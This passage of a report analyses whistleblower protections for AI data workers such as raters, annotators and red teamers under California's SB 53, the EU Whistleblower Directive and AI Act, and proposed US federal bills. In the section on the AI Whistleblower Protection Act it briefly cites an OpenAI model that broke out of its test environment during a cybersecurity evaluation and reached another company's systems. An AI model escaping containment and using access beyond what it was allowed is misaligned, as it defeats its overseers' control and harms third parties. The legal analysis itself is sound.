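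Business groups opposed any special rule for AI. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's briefing on the amended bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they argued that existing law sets a clear boundary because it protects reports of illegal conduct. Researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, they said, so a company could not easily tell when an employee's warning had legal protection. This is a reasonable objection to vague definitions, but it applies equally to employees and contractors.

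Cost does not explain the change well either. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on the earlier version, including eight staff. But that version also made the department responsible for handling developers' incident reports, a job the amendments moved to the Office of Emergency Services. The estimates do not show how much the state saved by excluding contractors, which may have been very little.

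Critics of the narrower definition argued that it excluded many of the people most likely to notice a problem. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and LawAI notes that developers often use them for red teaming and safety evaluations. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the new definition concerning. The Public Press also found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors who report safety hazards.

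Protecting trade secrets is a weak argument against reports that go only to officials. SB 53 keeps whistleblowers' reports out of the public records system and requires the attorney general to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. The same safeguards would have applied to contractors' reports. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers contractors, so Congress evidently did not think only employees could be trusted to make such reports.

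The argument that limiting protection leads to better-informed reports supports limits based on a worker's role, but not on their type of contract. A freelance biologist who spends six months testing whether a model can help make a pathogen knows more about that danger than most of the developer's permanent staff. SB 1047 would have covered the biologist and left out most ordinary raters. SB 53 could have kept SB 1047's role-based test for contractors, which would have addressed much of the concern about large numbers of poor reports.

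Restricting the law to a small group may also make reporting riskier for the people it covers. LawAI warns that companies will probably be able to identify anonymous whistleblowers, especially if only covered employees can use the internal channel. If only a dozen people can use the channel and only two of them worked on the test in question, leaving off a name will not hide who sent the report. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify whistleblowers.

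## European Union law, which covers contractors and suppliers' staff

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers the self-employed and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, whereas California's legislators removed contractors from their AI law in 2025. Since August 2026, the directive has applied to reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. Thomas Le Bonniec, who reviewed recordings from Apple's voice assistant, Siri, spoke out before member states had to apply the directive.

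### What Le Bonniec heard

In 2019 Le Bonniec worked in Ireland for Globe Technical Services, an Apple subcontractor. Saleem (2025), in *Voice Recording Retentions By Siri Land Apple In Hot Water In France*, places the job in Cork. Le Bonniec listened to thousands of recordings to help improve Siri's responses. According to a Politico report quoted in *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*, he said the recordings could reveal intimate moments and confidential information, and could be used to identify users. He also said devices had often started recording when nobody meant to call Siri, and that he had heard people discuss cancer, dead relatives, sex and drugs.

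The Guardian revealed Apple's review programme in July 2019 without naming its source. Apple suspended the programme the next month and apologised. It later resumed reviews only for users who had opted in, and used its own employees to listen. The Guardian reported that more than 300 contractors in Cork lost their work. As at Sama, the client took the work away from everybody after a disclosure about privacy.

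Le Bonniec had left that summer because he objected to the job on ethical grounds. In May 2020 he identified himself in an open letter to Europe's data protection authorities, complaining that they had not acted. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Apple's lead data protection regulator in the EU, said it had raised the matter with the company in 2019 and was following up. It has not announced any penalty over the recordings.

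French prosecutors took more interest five years later. In February 2025 the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint based on his testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025) reported in October that the Paris prosecutor had referred the investigation to France's cybercrime office. No charges appear to have followed so far.

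Apple replied that it had never sold Siri data or used it to create marketing profiles, according to SC Media's *France opens probe into Apple's Siri data practices*. That doesn't answer Le Bonniec's main complaint, that Apple recorded people without their knowledge and let strangers listen. He told Politico he wanted the investigation to establish how many recordings Apple had made since 2014 and where it stored them, neither of which a reviewer in Cork could have found out.

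### Who the directive covers, and for what

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, required member states to pass laws meeting its minimum standards by December 2021. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work. Article 4 covers employees, the self-employed, volunteers, trainees and "any persons working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers".

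The protection therefore covers a rater on a vendor's payroll and a freelancer on a platform, who does not first have to prove that the platform is really an employer. It continues after the work has ended, and it also covers people who discover something during recruitment, which could include an unpaid trial task.

Article 5 allows a vendor's employee to report the developer, a point New York's law leaves open. The breach can be in the organisation where the person works, or in another one with which that person "is or was in contact through his or her work". A rater who knows the developer only by the code name Jellyfish Rubrics still works with its model all day, so a court would have little reason to agree if the developer argued that the rater had never been in contact with it.

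Article 4 also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report, and companies that the reporter works for. Article 19 lists cancelling a contract for goods or services early as a form of retaliation. These articles suggest that a vendor could bring a claim if a developer dropped it because one of its workers had gone to a regulator. A vendor might hesitate to sue its largest client, and the client could say, as Meta did about Sama, that the work was not good enough. But the articles offer the only protection described so far that addresses the loss of the whole contract.

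The directive is more restrictive about what people can report. The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists, which include product safety, public health, consumer protection and the protection of personal data. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that follows the wording of the rules but defeats their purpose. Workers can also report a reasonable suspicion of a breach, an attempt to conceal one, or a breach that is very likely to happen.

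Under Article 6, workers can be mistaken as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope. They also would not have to allege fraud, as Brook Jackson needed to in Texas, because a breach of EU rules on public health is enough.

### Regulators first, the press on conditions

Private companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and tell the reporter within a further three months what they have done about it. They must open the channel to their own workers but can choose whether to open it to freelancers and suppliers' staff, so a developer can lawfully refuse to let a vendor's rater use its channel.

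The rater can instead go straight to a public authority. The directive requires member states to encourage internal reporting, but under Article 10 workers are protected even if they don't report internally first. Each state must designate authorities to receive reports, give them adequate resources and make sure they follow up. An authority that cannot deal with a report must pass it to one that can. Data workers need this rule because they may not know whether a privacy regulator or a consumer agency should handle a report about a bad answer.

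Article 15 protects people who disclose a breach publicly if they have already reported it to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. It also protects them if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authority would risk retaliation or achieve little.

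These conditions address the objection that officials could ignore reports if a confidential official channel were the only protected route. Officials know that if they ignore a report, the reporter may then lawfully take it to a newspaper.

Article 21 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once workers show that they made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The company then has to prove that it had good grounds for its actions. If an Outlier freelancer's task queue emptied after a report, the platform would have to explain why. Article 19 lists loss of income and loss of business as forms of retaliation, so an empty queue can count even if nobody has been dismissed.

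### The agreement and the trade secrets

People who report in line with the directive are not considered to have broken any restriction on disclosing information, and they "shall not incur liability of any kind" for the report. This protection applies only if they had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach.

This test is slightly more forgiving than the one US courts use, because it still protects a worker who reasonably misjudges how much evidence the authority needs. Mary Cafasso would probably have failed it too. Under Article 21, ordinary law still applies to anything a worker did that wasn't necessary to reveal the breach.

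The article also protects workers from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, such as hacking or copying illegal images. An annotator who keeps an ordinary screenshot may break a platform's rules, but breaking those rules is not in itself a crime.

Under Article 24, workers cannot lose these rights through "any agreement, policy, form or condition of employment", including an arbitration clause they accepted in advance. States must also penalise companies that hinder reporting, retaliate, or bring vexatious lawsuits against people who report. A company would find it hard to defend a letter threatening to enforce an NDA against someone who had written to a regulator.

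But the directive does not expressly require companies to mention these protections in their NDAs. Authorities must explain on their websites when people who report are not liable for breaching confidentiality, but this helps only workers who look there.

Developers could also sue under national laws based on the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016. But the Whistleblower Directive makes it lawful under the 2016 directive to disclose a trade secret in a protected report. Authorities may use the secret only as needed to follow up on the report.

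The Trade Secrets Directive has its own exception for reports that the Whistleblower Directive does not cover. It protects people who disclose a secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity", but only if they acted to protect the general public interest. Misconduct need not be illegal, so the exception could help a worker who reveals a danger that breaks no rule. It does not specify who may receive the secret. Like the American immunity, it is a defence to a trade-secret claim, so the worker would have to contest a claim under the NDA separately.

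### When protection under the AI Act began

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date.

Before then, it was less clear who was protected. According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission said that protection against retaliation would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act, although the directive already covered some reports because they also concerned product safety, privacy or another listed area. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Act is itself a product safety law and so fell within the directive from the start. That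 argument could still matter to someone who reported a breach before August 2026.

The EU amended the Act that summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, but did not change Article 87. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that dates the amendments do not address stay the same.

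Protection therefore began on time, but more than a year before many of the rules that people might report a company for breaking take effect. A data worker who notices that a high-risk system falls short of the postponed requirements may have no breach to report until those requirements apply.

The rules on general-purpose models, which include those behind chatbots, already apply. Developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them and must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A vendor's red teamer who learned that a developer had marked an evaluation complete when nobody had done it could have strong grounds for a report.

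The Omnibus also added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not market an AI system intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Red teamers are unusually well placed to help enforce the ban because they find out whether an output is reproducible. If a European vendor's staff saw what some of xAI's tutors described, they might now have a breach of the AI Act to report.

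### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the channel is for people "professionally connected" to providers of these models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. Pingen counts contractors among these people, and AIWI counts suppliers. A rater who works for a vendor therefore appears to qualify.

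The EU AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own model, with some exceptions, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. These include much of what data workers rate, such as a developer's own chatbot or AI-written answers in a major search engine.

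Users can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions, which they can answer while remaining anonymous. This is particularly useful in data work because a rater's first report is likely to leave out something an investigator needs, such as the date the instructions changed.

AIWI says that three staff members receive all the reports, and that the office needs a whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the Commission on the tool, so it is not wholly independent, but it acknowledges that it cannot verify how these protections work in practice.

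Pingen explains that the office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Commission has a second form for complaints from the general public, but people who use it must identify themselves, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

A vendor might use its task logs to work out who sent an anonymous report. The directive would still protect the rater, because Article 6 covers anonymous reporters who are later identified. The article also treats reports to EU bodies the same as reports to national authorities.

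The Commission does not appear to have published figures on the tool's use. The training company AI CERTs says a similar channel for the EU's digital competition rules received 20 reports in 2024. If the AI tool receives about as many, its staff will have far fewer reports to sort through than the SEC's. So few reports could also mean that few people know the channel exists.

The AI Office can do much more with a warning than California's Office of Emergency Services can. The European Union's 2026 amendments let it inspect premises, demand access to the system, order a company to preserve documents and impose fines, for the AI systems it supervises. A rater who can describe the problem precisely therefore has less need to copy anything.

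### Le Bonniec's case under today's rules

Le Bonniec would qualify easily today. He worked for a contractor, and it would not matter that he had left before he gave his name. He reported the misuse of personal data, which is on the directive's list. He had reasonable grounds for what he said about the recordings because he had heard them himself, even though he could not know how many Apple held.

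Sending his letter to the data protection authorities would count as an external report. If an NDA forbade him to describe the recordings, neither Apple nor the subcontractor could use it against him for that report. To hand over recordings as proof, he would need good reason to think the authority could not get them from Apple.

Publishing the letter at the same time would be the weak point in his case. Because he had not given the authorities three months to respond to a report of his own, he would have to rely on Article 15's second set of conditions and argue that the authorities were unlikely to deal with the problem effectively. He could point out that Ireland's regulator had known about the recordings since the previous summer without announcing an investigation. Apple could answer that it had already acted by suspending and changing the programme. A cautious lawyer would tell him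 to send the letter privately and wait for a response before publishing it.

He would have had some protection in 2019, because Ireland had passed a whistleblower law covering contractors in 2014. His case better illustrates a problem that neither law solves. He reached the right authorities, but they took no visible action that satisfied him. The directive now entitles someone who reports a concern to receive feedback and to be told the final outcome of any investigation, but it does not guarantee a particular result.

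A national privacy regulator would probably have been a better place for his complaint than the AI Office's tool, because recording people without their knowledge is mainly a breach of data protection law, which those regulators enforce. He might have had something to report to the AI Office if the recordings had also revealed a breach of the AI Act.

### Dangers that break no EU law, and differences between countries

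To rely on the directive, the annotator who saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of painkiller would need to connect the answer to a breach of EU law, even if the answer might kill someone. A false claim to customers that doctors check the advice would qualify, because misleading commercial practices fall under consumer protection. If the developer made no such claim, she would have to make more difficult arguments about product safety or the AI Act.

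The directive allows countries to protect more kinds of reports than it requires, and some do. France also protects reports of a threat to the public interest, and Ireland protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. The annotator would have a better case in either country than under the directive alone.

The Irish law does not cover a problem that the worker or the employer is responsible for detecting, unless the employer has itself done something wrong or failed to act. A vendor could argue that this exception applies to raters because their job is to find dangerous answers. The annotator would therefore do better to report that her manager told her to approve the answer than to report the answer itself.

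Countries also differ on anonymous reports, because the directive lets each one decide whether companies and authorities must accept them. Several passed their laws years late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay. A freelancer who lives in Spain and rates answers for an Irish vendor may need a lawyer to find out which country's law applies.

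### Reviewers employed outside the EU

It is unsettled whether the directive protects a reviewer in Nairobi who works for a European company's supplier. Article 4 does not require people to live or work in the EU, and its wording on suppliers' staff is broad enough to include such a reviewer. But a directive sets out what member states must put in their own laws, and those laws do not normally govern a dismissal by a Kenyan employer. AIWI takes the narrower view that protection from retaliation depends on a contract governed by EU law.

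The directive may protect a reviewer in Nairobi better against a lawsuit than against losing their job. If a developer sued the reviewer in an Irish court for breaking an NDA, the judge would apply the law of a member state, and the reviewer could at least argue that the directive protected them from liability. Getting the job back would be much harder, because an Irish judge has little power over a vendor in Nairobi.

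AIWI says people outside the EU can still use the AI Office's tool, and compares this to the SEC accepting tips from abroad. But the AI Office offers no rewards. A reviewer in Nairobi who sent it a warning would be relying on anonymity for protection, and on Kenyan law if their identity became known.

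## Bills in the US Congress to protect AI whistleblowers

No federal law in the United States specifically protects people who warn that an AI system is dangerous. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect them, including the freelancers whom California's law leaves out. It would give a vendor's employees only limited protection, because it would bar only the vendor from retaliating against them. An AI developer that had a vendor's rater taken off its project for reporting a danger would probably not be breaking the law.

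Congress has faced a similar problem with the government's own suppliers. An existing law protects people who work for federal contractors and subcontractors, and in 2026 both houses passed bills to widen it. Those bills directly address retaliation requested by a customer, but only when the customer is the government.

### What people could report

AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements discourage current and former staff from taking concerns to the government, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, so a freelancer on an annotation platform would not have to argue about employment status first. It would also cover people who don't work on safety and people at smaller developers.

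The bill covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability", which means a security lapse that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. The term does not include a fault in a model's safeguards, so a red teamer who got a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon would have to report it as an "AI violation" instead.

Under the bill, an AI violation can be any breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say the bill's defining feature is that it protects reports of such dangers. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation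 and reached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

The annotator who saw a chatbot recommend a dangerous dose of painkiller would have a much better case under this bill than under California's AI law, which requires a catastrophe. She would need only a reasonable belief that a violation had occurred. If her manager had told her to approve the answer, she would have direct evidence that the problem had been handled badly. But if she had only marked the answer down, the developer might have fixed the fault the next day without her knowing.

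The definition of AI excludes everyday commercial products with built-in AI, such as word processors. A company could argue that the exclusion covers a search engine with AI-written answers, which some of Google's raters grade. The argument might fail because the definition separately includes machine learning techniques, but a rater would need a lawyer to assess the risk.

Under the bill, workers could take a concern to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor, or someone else at their employer who they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with it. The bill does not require reports to be confidential, so it could protect a letter like the one Ed Stackhouse wrote for a public Senate hearing. It does not protect disclosures to the press.

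### Complaints, remedies and the confidentiality agreement

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker had caused the delay in bad faith. A worker who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. For a freelancer paid by the task, double back pay could be a small sum, so the prospect of legal fees may do more to persuade a lawyer to take the case.

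Workers could miss the bill's deadline for a first complaint, which is much shorter than its deadline for a lawsuit. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), lists a time limit of six years after the retaliation, or three years after the worker discovers the key facts if that is later, with a maximum of ten years. In the bill, those limits apply to the lawsuit. The first complaint has to follow the procedures of a federal aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. A 90-day deadline defeated many early claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, so the sponsors would do well to write a longer one into the bill.

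No contract could waive a worker's rights under the bill, and an arbitration clause signed in advance could not keep a case out of court. A vendor that dismissed someone for writing to a regulator could not use the NDA as a defense. But the bill does not expressly give workers immunity from lawsuits for breach of contract. It would also still allow companies to ask workers to sign broad NDAs, even though Coons's office cited the deterrent effect of these agreements as a reason for the bill.

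### What happened to the bill in 2026

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 organisations that backed the bill in June 2025, including Psst and The Signals Network. But the Senate version, S. 1792, has not advanced since it was referred to a committee in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Both it and the House version, H.R. 3460, will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them.

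On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Coons filed an amendment to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as number 6115, among more than 200 amendments that senators filed that day. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", which for a newly filed amendment means that senators may take it up later. It is unclear whether the final bill will include it.

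The original bill already protects both employees and contractors, a point made in the AIWI and CARMA analysis. A month later, Sayidali and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that analysis, wrote that the defence version improves on the original by protecting contractors as well as employees. The confusion may come partly from the word "contractor", which can mean a freelancer or a company such as a vendor. The original bill treats freelancers as independent contractors and a vendor's staff as employees, so it covers both.

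The Great American AI Act, a much larger bipartisan proposal that was circulating as a draft by August 2026, would also protect both employees and independent contractors, but it covers a much narrower range of reports. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, section 113 prohibits "AI companies" from retaliating against either group for lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law. The summary mentions no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. It also does not specify whether a vendor that only labels data counts as an AI company.

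The draft would at least add federal requirements whose violations workers could report. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire a licensed organisation to audit them. A red teamer who knew that a developer had skipped a test required by its plan could report that. The annotator with the painkiller answer would probably have nothing to report, since the summary doesn't mention any provision that would make bad medical advice illegal.

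For three years, the draft would also override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, probably including much of California's SB 53. Generally applicable laws would remain in force, so New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 would still protect data workers. A safety employee at a Californian developer could lose more, because SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic but legal risk might disappear and section 113 would not replace it.

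Whistleblower groups had objected to this kind of trade in December 2025. Transparency International U.S.'s *Whistleblower Coalition Letter Oppose Federal Preemption* (2025) urged Congress to pass Grassley's bill in addition to state protections, "never instead of" them. The groups argued that the bill could fulfil its potential only if there were meaningful AI laws, which they did not expect if Congress stopped states from making them. This objection is stronger against section 113 than against Grassley's bill, which would still cover dangers that no law addresses. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which followed in July 2026, contains no whistleblower protections.

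### A rater removed at the developer's request

Suppose a vendor in Texas employs the annotator. She writes to the Federal Trade Commission that her manager told her to approve the painkiller answer. The Commission questions the developer, which infers from its task logs that she wrote. The developer then asks the vendor to take her off the project, and the vendor agrees.

The annotator is a covered individual and may report to the Commission, but the bill's definition of an employer is a problem for her. An employer is any person "who pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work provided to that person. The vendor clearly qualifies. The developer receives her work but pays the vendor for it, so on the most natural reading it is not her employer. The House version, available on congress.wiki, uses the same definition.

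Her lawyer could argue that the developer pays her through the vendor, especially if the developer sets her hours and tasks. The bill prohibits an employer from retaliating "directly or indirectly", but those words describe how an employer might retaliate, so she would still have to show that the developer was an employer. Her position would be stronger if she were a freelancer and the developer paid her directly, because the developer would then fit the definition.

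She could still bring a claim against the vendor. Losing the project would almost certainly count as retaliation if it left her without work, since the bill covers suspension as well as dismissal. If the vendor moved her to another project on the same pay, she would have to show that her terms of employment had become worse. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a sex discrimination case about a police sergeant's transfer, the Supreme Court made a similar claim easier to prove by requiring some harm from the transfer, but not significant harm. A move from skilled medical grading to labelling street signs might be enough, particularly if it damaged her prospects.

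The vendor would probably reply that it was only following its client's request. Under the aviation law's rules, she would need to show that her report contributed to her removal. The vendor would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed her even if she had not made the report. That would be hard if it knew why the developer wanted her removed, because the developer would not have asked if she hadn't written the letter.

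The vendor has a better defence if the developer gave no reason for its decision, because under the Labor Department's rules for these complaints, the department looks for evidence that the employer knew or suspected that the worker had made a report. A developer with good lawyers would therefore tell the vendor as little as possible. Even if the annotator won, the vendor would pay for the developer's decision, which it had little power to refuse, and the developer would pay nothing.

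The definition also affects whom she can safely tell. The bill protects a report to her supervisor or to someone else who works for her employer, so an email to the developer's safety team would not be protected. She would have more protection if she wrote to a senator, which is a strange result for a law about dangerous AI because only the developer can fix the model.

A reviewer in Nairobi would probably have no claim against either company. The bill does not mention work done abroad, so a court would probably limit it to the United States, as the judges in *Carnero* limited Sarbanes-Oxley.

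### The changes that AIWI and CARMA want

AIWI and CARMA support the bill but proposed many amendments in July 2026. The most important one for data workers concerns people whom a developer does not employ. Gitau and colleagues had in mind researchers at independent organisations that test models before release, sometimes through unpaid partnerships. Such a researcher may discover that a developer has published only its favourable results, but works for neither the developer nor a company the developer pays.

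They suggest protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also widen the definition of an employer to include any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer through a written contract. A developer that could have a vendor's rater removed would fit that description, so a rater removed at the developer's request could bring a claim against it.

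Congress has had to correct a narrow definition before. According to Gitau and colleagues, Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy complained in 2010 about how the Labor Department was interpreting Sarbanes-Oxley. The department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Congress amended the law that year to cover subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court extended it to contractors' staff in *Lawson*.

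Under the amendment, a developer could still ask for a rater's removal when the rater's work is poor, but it would have to keep a record of its reasons. That seems a modest burden for a company whose vendors already score their raters' accuracy.

Another proposal would drop the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that workers could report a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the company had responded. Gitau and colleagues say no other federal whistleblower law contains such a test. They argue that under this test workers would have to show both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and that an employer could defeat a claim by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic".

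The first part of this argument is slightly overstated, because the bill also protects people who are reasonably mistaken about whether there was a violation. But a data worker may struggle to show even a reasonable belief about the developer's response, because a rater who flags an answer rarely hears what the developer did next. Companies might say that the test gives them a chance to fix a problem before somebody takes it to the government. A rule encouraging people to report internally first, with an exception for urgent dangers, would serve that purpose without requiring them to judge a response they cannot see.

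Gitau and colleagues also want a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It would cover any agreement that workers could reasonably understand as a restriction on reporting. They argue that the bill as written helps people who know their rights and are willing to risk a dispute, but that many others would stay silent because they believed their NDA barred them from reporting. The research on state NDA laws supports this, since workers wrote more negative reviews after those laws passed. A company could comply by adding a clear exception to its standard contract, so cost would be a weak objection to the rule.

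The most controversial proposal would protect some public disclosures. Workers could go to the press if their earlier reports had not led to adequate action within a reasonable time. They could also do so if they reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Classified information would remain excluded. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that protecting direct public disclosure would be new in American law, but argue that without this protection, a worker ignored by officials must stay silent or give up all protection.

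These conditions resemble the European Union's, except that the EU directive gives authorities a fixed period of three or six months to act. A rater and a developer could interpret a "reasonable period" very differently. Publication would also expose more confidential material than a report to an agency, though an amendment could reduce that risk by protecting only the disclosure of what the public needs to understand the danger.

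Some of the smaller proposals would also help data workers. A court would presume that harm within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise, which would help a freelancer whose task queue emptied the week after they made a report. Court orders could keep people in their jobs while their cases continued, and a company could be fined up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue for each violation. Another proposal, to protect employees' shares, would do little for raters, though it would matter a great deal to engineers at a developer.

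Companies and trade associations do not appear to have published objections to the bill or these amendments. If they did object, they would probably repeat the business groups' objection to SB 53, that employers could not easily tell which warnings the law protected. Congress could answer that federal employees have been able to report "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts have experience applying that phrase.

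### The protection for federal contractors' staff

Some data workers already have a federal right to report danger, though few probably know it. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, which dates from the defence bill for 2013, protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients. A similar provision, section 4701 of title 10, covers work for the Defense Department and NASA.

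Under section 4712, an employee may report what they reasonably believe is evidence of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They do not have to show that anyone broke a law or failed to respond. They may also report gross waste, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, or a violation of law related to a federal contract. They can report to a member of Congress, an agency's inspector general, a federal official who oversees the contract, or a law enforcement agency.

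The law also protects reports to someone at "the contractor" or "subcontractor" who is responsible for investigating misconduct. A vendor's rater could argue that this includes the developer when the developer is the main contractor and the vendor works under it. The rater could not make a comparable argument under Grassley's AI bill. The law also has longer deadlines than the bill, giving workers three years to complain to the inspector general.

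Whether these protections apply depends on who pays for the data work. If the Department of Veterans Affairs hired a company to build a chatbot for patients, and that company hired a vendor to grade the chatbot's answers, the vendor's employees would have a strong case for protection. People who label satellite images for a Defense Department contractor would also have a strong case, but under section 4701.

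The rater's position is much less certain when a federal agency buys access to a chatbot sold to everybody. The vendor may have been grading that chatbot for years before the government became a customer. The developer could argue that the vendor was never a subcontractor on the government's contract, because it worked on the product as a whole. The rater could respond that the government's users receive the answers the vendor grades. Much would depend on the wording of the companies' contracts, which the rater is unlikely to have seen.

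When a project has a code name, workers may not know that the government is a customer. Congress or the agencies could fix this fairly easily by requiring vendors to put a notice with the inspector general's address on the task page of any project these laws cover.

### The bills to widen it

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) would make several changes to both provisions. The most relevant to the annotator's case concerns reprisals ordered by a customer. Currently, a contractor may not retaliate at a federal official's request unless the request is a binding instruction that the official has authority to give. The bill would remove this exception by stating that no official has authority to request a reprisal. It would also allow inspectors general to propose disciplinary action against an official who requests one.

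This closely resembles the problem of a developer that asks a vendor to remove a rater. The customer does not employ the worker, but the supplier depends on the customer and will usually do as it asks. Congress evidently recognises that a retaliation law has to bind the customer as well. Grassley, who also co-sponsored a Senate bill on contractors, could borrow the idea for his AI bill by prohibiting any company from asking a supplier to punish a covered individual.

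The House bill's new definition of a "protected individual" could help freelancers. The present law mainly covers contractors' employees, but the new definition also includes contractors and subcontractors themselves. A freelancer with their own contract to grade answers for a government project could therefore argue that they are a subcontractor. A vendor might also have a claim of its own if a developer dropped it for reporting a danger to an inspector general, much as it might under the EU directive.

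The bill would protect people who refuse an order to break a law or rule related to the contract. Under current law, workers cannot waive their "rights and remedies", but in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) a federal appeals court held that an employer could still send a case to private arbitration. The House bill would add the worker's choice of "forum" to the rights that no agreement, including an arbitration clause, can remove. This would matter on platforms like HumanSignal's, where most disputes go to arbitration.

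These bills have advanced much further through Congress than the AI bill. The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, by unanimous consent on 21 May 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The House passed its own, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July, according to Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

The two houses still had to agree on one text. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* notes that the House bill leaves out contractors who work for the intelligence agencies. An earlier Senate bill, which passed in April, expressly covered them, according to Bill Sponsor's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025). The choice between the two versions could therefore decide whether people who label surveillance images are protected. Newsroom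 America reported that the House listed the Senate's bill for debate on 30 November. That bill does not appear to have become law yet, but if the House passes it unchanged, it will go straight to the president.

An executive order of 20 November may make suppliers more nervous about Congress in the meantime. Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, reports that the order requires contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information and to follow White House instructions on what to withhold. Agencies are to consider ending the contracts of companies that do not comply or barring them from future work.

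The order, as Will describes it, concerns requests from Congress to companies. It should not stop a rater from writing to a senator, because an executive order cannot cancel a statutory right. But a senator who received the rater's letter would probably want to ask the vendor for its grading instructions, and the White House could now tell the vendor to withhold them. Writing to an inspector general may be more useful, because inspectors general already have legal powers to obtain a contractor's records.

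## AI companies' own reporting channels and promises not to silence staff

A developer could help data workers without waiting for Congress by opening its own hotline to vendors' raters and telling its vendors that no confidentiality agreement may stop a safety report. But AI companies have made most of their promises about reporting to their own employees, who were the ones asking for them.

### The Right to Warn letter

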